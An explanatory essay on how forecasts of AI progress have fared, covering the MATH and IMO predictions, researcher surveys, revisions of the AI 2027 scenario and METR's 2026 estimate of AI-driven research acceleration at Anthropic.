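The test was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems published in 2021 by the research group of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Most people would score below 50% on it, and the best program at the time scored 6.9%. That August, Steinhardt opened a contest to forecast the best scores on MATH and three other tests at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays professionals for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each test. Steinhardt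 (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

| Test | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

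The forecasters also gave ranges around these point estimates, and the results for MATH and MMLU fell far outside the likely part of those ranges. They had not expected the best MATH score to pass 50% until 2025, about three years later than it did.

The size of the error in 2022 depended partly on luck. Google announced the 50.3% score on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. But the forecasts for later years would still have been too low if the announcement had come a few days later.

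Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had just done a bad job. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter, which probably made some of them look too confident. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record, replied that even without the limit, the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting team, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit. The team had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

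Steinhardt hadn't expected such fast progress either, and found the contest's forecast for 2025 surprisingly high when he first saw it. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what programs could do.

A very low score is a poor guide to how long a test will remain difficult for AI. A commenter on Steinhardt's article mentions LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Scores often rise this way because they follow an S-shaped curve even when the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a program's odds of solving a problem rise tenfold each year. If its score starts at 1%, it will score about 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% in the following years. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would predict 17% for the third instead of 50%.

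The shape of the curve doesn't fully explain the forecasting error on MATH. In 2021, the odds of a model solving a problem were about 1 to 13, and the forecast of 12.7% implied that they would roughly double. Instead, they rose nearly 14-fold in less than a year.

### How Minerva reached 50%

The program that scored 50.3% was Minerva, a language model that Google had adapted for mathematics by combining four techniques:

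1. Google started with PaLM, a large general language model it had announced that April.
2. It trained the model further on mathematical text, about 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of it.
3. It had the model write out its reasoning step by step before giving an answer.
4. It had the model attempt each problem many times, then took the most common answer.

The MATH results available to forecasters in 2021 came from older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used neither step-by-step reasoning nor voting. Anyone who extrapolated from those results left out techniques that researchers had not yet applied to the test.

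Voting helps when a model is right fairly often and its wrong answers vary. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 60% of its attempts at 10 out of 100 problems, and never solves the others. It will score about 6% with one attempt at each problem. With a vote over many attempts it will score about 10%, because the right answer nearly always wins on the 10 problems it can sometimes solve. Now suppose that further training raises the number of such problems from 10 to 50:

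| Model | One attempt | Vote over many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 6% | 10% |
| After further training | 30% | 50% |

Training alone adds 24 percentage points and voting alone adds 4, but together they add 44, a synergy of 16 points. In ratios, training multiplies the score by 5 and voting multiplies it by 1.67, while the two together multiply it by 8.3, which is the product of their separate effects and so shows no synergy. As with AlphaGo, whether the two methods show synergy depends on the scale used to measure them.

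These numbers are invented. To measure the synergy in Minerva, researchers would need scores for the same model with and without each technique. The jump from 7% to 50% doesn't measure it, because the two scores come from different models.

Progress in the following year looks more like an accumulation of separate improvements. The best score reached 69.6% by June 2023, when OpenAI adapted its GPT-4 model to mathematics. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, attributes about 6 points of the gain to a larger and better-trained model, and about 8 to training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions. These are rough guesses that assume the gains are additive. A year earlier, he had listed possible improvements and expected only some to happen, but most did. A better method than voting for choosing among attempts would have added about 10 more points, but that result didn't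 count because the developers had used training data that the rules excluded.

Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023 was good. The result fell at his 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. The public forecasts on Metaculus were about as accurate. He and the Metaculus forecasters had seen Minerva's result before they answered, so they may have learned from the surprise of 2022.

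Other forecasters fared worse. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts on AI and generalist forecasters with strong records made predictions and then tried to persuade each other. In the first round, the generalists' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. The actual score passed 55% a year early. The AI experts forecast much higher scores, with a median of 80% for 2024 by the final round. They may simply have heard about Minerva, which came out close to the first deadline.

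### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems each year for the world's best high-school students. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed when an AI would win a gold medal there. Christiano (2022) recorded their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher.

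OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal results in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the prediction had come true.

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but he also thought gold was unlikely. Christiano proposed scoring the disagreement in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for what happened. Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so Yudkowsky gained one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit would lead an undecided observer to trust one forecaster twice as much as the other, but Christiano thought even that might be too much, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

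Some amateurs made better predictions than either of them. Soon after Christiano published the predictions, a trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, reported lowering the market's probability of a gold medal from 58% to 40%.

Christiano had also said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, though by less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. The 2025 result roughly fit that exception. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the experimental models didn't solve the hardest problem.

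Gold may also have been an easier target than it sounded. In the comments under Christiano's post, a former silver medallist and competition juror argued that some Olympiad problems are hard for students but routine for a machine given enough time. In 2015, for example, a program might have earned 35 of the 42 points without being able to solve anything like the sixth problem. Christiano largely agreed, and had allowed for this by giving AI twice the chance of winning gold as of solving the hardest problem.

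By 2025, AI was already close to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A Google system had reached silver-medal standard the year before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the 2025 contest, fully solved one of that year's problems and came close on two others when graders took the best of four attempts. Christiano's 2021 forecast was too pessimistic, but a forecaster in June 2025 would have had much better evidence.

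A commenter under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* worries that a winning model might have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. This concern is serious for MATH, whose problems have been public since 2021. The contest rules banned training on the test questions, but a company that trains on much of the internet can include some by accident. The concern is weaker for the Olympiad result because the organisers set new problems every year, though a new problem may still resemble an old one.

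### How reasoning models combine techniques

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. The resulting systems, called reasoning models, do especially well at hard problems in mathematics, programming and science.

A language model is first pretrained on a huge collection of writing, including a good deal of mathematics. It then undergoes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training favours the reasoning that led to correct answers, much as AlphaGo's training favoured winning moves in self-play. Given a new problem, the finished model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, which takes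 more computation than answering at once.

There is a good reason to expect these techniques to help each other. Reinforcement learning of this kind has little to work with if every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts |
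|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 20 | 96% |

A weak model would learn almost nothing from reinforcement learning on a hard problem, because it would rarely succeed and training would have little to reinforce. A better pretrained model could learn from the same problem quickly. Longer reasoning also helps, because a model with time to check its work will succeed more often. Someone who tested reinforcement learning on a weak model might conclude that it hardly works, and then forecast too late a date.

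This argument supports synergy but doesn't measure it. Silver and colleagues measured how AlphaGo's parts worked together by removing them one at a time. The scores of finished reasoning models can't show how much the techniques strengthened one another, because companies were also training larger models on better data. Steady gains from each technique could produce the same scores without synergy. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that a low score would rise slowly would have been wrong.

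Mathematics suits this method unusually well. A program can check a numerical answer instantly, so a company can run millions of attempts without paying anyone to mark them. Checking a million business plans would be much harder. Success at mathematics is therefore stronger evidence about programming, where automatic tests are common, than about management or law.

Progress has also been uneven. Bengio and colleagues say that leading systems can answer expert-level questions in mathematics but still struggle with some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. In Steinhardt's first contest, the forecast that was too optimistic was for the test using images deliberately altered to fool the program. That test is closer to the problem with driverless cars, which also have to handle situations that cause errors.

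### FrontierMath and research mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of much harder problems. Those in its top level, Tier 4, can take professional mathematicians a long time. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models.

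The two scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been about 9% on the rest. So the errors can explain only a small part of the rise.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) argues that forecasters often ignore such changes when they extend a trend in scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, one of the tests in Steinhardt's contest, and on a harder successor. On one scale, the models differed about as much on the new test as on the old one, while on another scale they differed nearly twice as much on the new test. A forecaster who joins the two sets of scores can therefore get different trends from the same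 models, depending on the scale. Six models are too few to provide much evidence about which scale is right, but the warning applies to any forecast that treats a revised test as the old one.

A rapid rise in scores also doesn't prove a forecast wrong unless someone forecast a slower rise. Tier 4 is better evidence of how soon a hard test can become useless than of how often forecasters are wrong. An article by Greg Burnham on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page suggests that new tests will have to be less convenient than the old ones in some way. They could require more than text, take much longer, be harder to grade, or cover work that human experts can't do better than AI.

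Saturating a test also isn't the same as doing the job it stands for. A Tier 4 problem has a definite answer that its author already knows, whereas a research mathematician has to choose a question worth asking, may not know whether it has an answer, and must convince others that the proof is correct. The commenter who worried about leaked Olympiad questions similarly argued that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities from winning a medal.

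Even so, forecasts about research mathematics may also have set dates that were too late. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed to fail within months, amid reports that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, although the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) found on closer inspection that the result was more ambiguous. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, their median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of such journals was 2066. By 2022 the median had moved to 2037.

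### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about much more than mathematics. One of its questions is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The latest round, which it took in December 2024 and published in September 2026, again moved the date earlier, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*:

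| Survey | Respondents | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

New evidence should move unbiased forecasts later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence that the original dates were too late, particularly since the same few advances probably influenced many respondents. The latest survey had a response rate of only 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less. The date for the full automation of every occupation was still 56 years later, in 2098.

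Nobody can check those dates yet, but AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared the forecasts with what had happened. Of the median dates from the 2016 survey that had proved wrong, six were too early and six too late, so he found no overall bias. The 2022 survey looked much worse, with nine milestones arriving earlier than the researchers forecast and none later.

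That count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because none of them could have proved too early by the time Alexander published his article in June 2023. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024.

His other evidence is stronger. For eight of the nine milestones, researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

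Alexander suspects that some respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable, much as Muehlhauser suggested for forecasts of human-level AI. If people always say that a fairly hard task is six years away, their forecast will look accurate if they made it six years before the task is done and foolish if they made it one year before. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later between them. That is halfway between keeping the date fixed and keeping the wait fixed.

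People also disagree about which milestones AI had reached. In a separate check, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore (2023) initially didn't count the high-school essay, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays at most 9 out of 20. Alexander counted it. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected to counting the milestones on sorting lists and writing Python code, because the survey had specified what kind of program must do them and what information it could have.

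AI Impacts asked researchers when each milestone would be feasible, whether or not anyone chose to attempt it. The researchers were confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, but it hadn't. A commenter under Levermore's article thinks this may only be because no leading laboratory had tried. If so, it would be unfair to score the forecast as too early, and correcting for such cases would make the researchers look more pessimistic overall.

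Levermore also measured accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The 2016 forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. Making every wait 1.5 times as long would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening the waits by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. So a standard correction in either direction would have made the forecasts less accurate, at least for 2016. Levermore later changed two of his verdicts, which made the score slightly worse but did not change this conclusion.

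### More recent forecasts

Experts may still be too pessimistic about tests like MATH. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel of AI experts to predict AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The test's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the forecast for 2026 is already too low because the Institute's question will count the highest score.

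A computer can check answers in programming, as in mathematics, so this case extends the pattern only a little. Forecasts on other subjects have erred in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

Forecasts for 2025 were better still. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were collectively about right on benchmarks, but expected too little growth in AI companies' revenue and too much public concern about AI. Moving every forecast earlier would have helped the Institute's panel but made these benchmark predictions worse.

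## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

AI research depends heavily on programming and mathematics, so progress in those subjects could speed up the research and bring forward other milestones. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which this happens very quickly. Ten months later, two of its authors judged that actual progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. By November 2026 they thought that progress on one measure had been faster than predicted.

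The scenario runs from 2025 to the end of 2027 and includes many figures that people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compare the early ones with what happened:

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants can order a meal but are unreliable and little used | Mid-2025 | Roughly correct |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | Mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
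| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| A leading company earns $18 billion a year | 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion |
| AI automates all coding | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

A scenario follows a single course of events, so its dates may differ from its authors' median forecasts. In his 2023 debate with Cotra and Erdil, Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median for AGI. By December 2025, his median for automating coding alone was late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

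### Grading the pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace of progress on each measure as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered that a worse guide. In July, preliminary work on newer data raised the overall figure to about 75%.

Grades like these depend on what the forecast was. One of the measures was the time horizon, METR's estimate of the longest tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it had grown at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they published that April, which contained an error.

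Lifland and Kokotajlo also worked out when the scenario's main events would happen at 65% of its pace. In the scenario, coding is automated 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives after 32 months. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, which moves the two events to late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they settled on mid-2028 and mid-2030.

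### Time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could handle programming tasks up to about 30 seconds long, GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in 2025.

These figures are for a 50% success rate, and they are much shorter at higher success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. So making tasks about 11 times shorter improved the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If the same relationship held for even shorter tasks, the model would have 16:1 odds, or a 94% chance, of succeeding at tasks of about two and a half minutes.

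To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is needed to automate programming. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered his requirement in April 2026 from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

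The effect of each change is easy to estimate. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the wait from that point would be:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 58 months | 42 months |
| One working year | 49 months | 36 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the wait by 22 months, but Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months, to mid-2028. His full model is more complicated because he thinks the doublings may come faster as AI improves.

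Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any does. In August the group therefore added two other methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the "uplift" AI gives programmers, meaning how many times faster they work with it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the uplift method. They subtract one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 and that the remainder doubled every 5 months, and thought that full automation would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

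The least certain input is the current uplift, or how much AI helps today. Anthropic's staff had put it at 4 in a survey, while Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound was 1.04, from the weaker result in METR's second trial with programmers. An uplift of 4 would bring the date when AI can do the whole job forward to September 2027, and 1.04 would push it back to about April 2030. A roughly fourfold difference in current uplift would therefore change the date by less than three years.

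### Which milestone moved

The group forecasts several milestones with similar names, so its revisions are easy to misread. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a higher standard, where the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

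| Milestone | Forecast made | Median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | New model using time horizons |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
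| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 | Same model |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | All the authors, some time in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. For the August dates, the forecasters assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible. The group also regraded the scenario that month and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

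### How AI could shorten its own timeline

If AI makes researchers more productive, progress that would have taken them two years might take one. For a milestone four years away at the old pace, the calculation is:

**at the old pace: 4 years of progress ÷ 1 = 4 years**

**at a sustained double pace: 4 years of progress ÷ 2 = 2 years**

The length of the wait depends on whether the doubling is sustained. If the pace doubles for only a year and then returns to normal, four years of progress take three years, because the first year covers two years of progress and the remaining two proceed at the normal pace. If the pace doubles now and doubles again a year later, the same progress takes 18 months.

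Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because they also wait for computers to run their experiments. Suppose half of a project's time goes on human work and half on waiting. Making the human work 12 times faster cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or 54% of what it was, so the project goes only 1.85 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

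Faster research produces better AI, which could speed up research again, but each advance may also be harder than the last. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months, and each advance makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. If each needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7, so progress accelerates. If each needs twice as much work, the second takes 16 months and the third 21. Progress then slows, even though AI helps just as much, because the work required grows faster than the speed of research.

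A company also has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August, which lowered its estimated probability of very rapid acceleration.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research inside an AI company. METR staff then studied the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work equalled that of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

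METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, much like the scale that Ho and colleagues built. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. As Costa found with other tests, the choice of scale can change the trend.

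The choice of company matters too. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less to the tests than others do. The different estimates would have these effects on a four-year wait:

| Estimate | Acceleration | Four years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative assumption | 1.1 | 3.6 years |
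| All developers | 1.4 | 2.9 years |
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 1.4 years |

A sudden jump in ability can also look like faster growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. A one-time jump worth a year of progress would shorten a four-year wait to three years, while a lasting doubling of the pace would shorten it to two. Scores for newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Outsiders relying only on released models would have waited months for the same evidence.

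Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but other explanations remain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas.

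In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive in October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR's first trial with programmers had also shown how badly people can misjudge such gains. The figure of 12 could still be consistent with METR's estimate. In the earlier example, where half the time is spent waiting, researchers who work 12 times as fast make the overall work only 1.85 times as fast.

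New methods can also accelerate progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so the invention of these models can't easily explain a change in late 2025. But companies may have learned to train them much better after that first release.

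In another analysis, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI. Their result is compatible with METR's finding about training computation, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the public report a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

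Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgment about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. But its earlier public report, in August, was more cautious than the private version. The public version said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, while the private one gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called more than twofold plausible. METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's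 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates sharply earlier. They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 2⁰·⁸, or 1.74. By their reckoning, AI didn't speed up progress this much in the scenario until five months later.

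This was the measure on which the scenario had been too slow. It doesn't mean the scenario predicted everything five months too late. Only three months earlier, the same group had graded overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The authors now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They reached their dates for the researcher by several methods:

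| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend how much uplift each point on Epoch's index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

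The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on Anthropic's figures or on METR's estimate, and one mistake could shift their results together. Most also extrapolate from trends that cover a short period. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

The last method also treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as certain, because it keeps only the matching runs. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of that speed-up by November was less than 4%. A forecaster who trusts that 4%, and then sees evidence ten times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't, should raise her probability to only about 29%. However, the low probability may show that the model was wrong. The authors looked for mistakes in it but reached no firm conclusion.

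METR's staff and several other close observers hadn't expected such a large acceleration either. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate is roughly right, their surprise is some evidence that informed people had set their dates too late.

### Real work inside AI companies

METR warned that its finding might be too high, partly because its index covers tasks that a computer or language model can grade. The index may exaggerate progress on messier work, where people have to decide what to do as well as do it (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

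*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, makes the strongest case that the difference is large. It uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

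Forecasters who estimate time horizons from Epoch's index get figures 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 curve is more than 100 times too long by this standard. Some of the gap was predictable, because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times for the estimates from the index, and more than ten times for the scenario.

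A constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only 20 months if the real horizon also doubled every four months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If it doubled only once a year, it would take five years to grow 33-fold.

His figures also have weaknesses. Researchers probably give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down the success rate even for tasks of the same length. Five months is also a short period for measuring a trend. And an AI that fails at a long task can still speed up research if a person checks its work and takes over when necessary. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI this way, as an assistant.

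So AI could be doubling the pace of research at Anthropic while being reliable only on short tasks. But the Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without human help, so Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the current speed-up will continue smoothly to full automation by 2027. Data from Anthropic would be a better test, since its models and staff may differ from those at OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic hasn't published any in the same detail.

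### Forecasts of automated coding that came too early

People inside AI companies have predicted faster automation than occurred. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would write all code for software engineers within a year. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers that August, and they said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to AI.

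These measure different things, since an engineer can have AI write every line and still spend the day deciding what it should write and checking the result. Even so, software engineers in general were still writing some of their code in March 2026. Amodei correctly predicted that AI would soon write much more code, but he allowed too little time for the last part of the job, as forecasters of driverless cars did.

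The independent forecasters whose 2025 benchmark predictions were about right overall also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, though by less. They predicted a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual best was 81%.

### Deliberate delay

The November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development, and some companies have said they want to slow it. In September 2026, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Nvidia head Jensen Huang disagreed.

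A pause delays AI no matter how hard AI is to build. In the arrival formula, a pause lowers the growth rate without changing the gap. If companies stopped all progress for a year and then resumed at the same pace, every milestone would arrive a year later. A company that had been moving at twice its old pace would lose as much progress as it used to make in two years.

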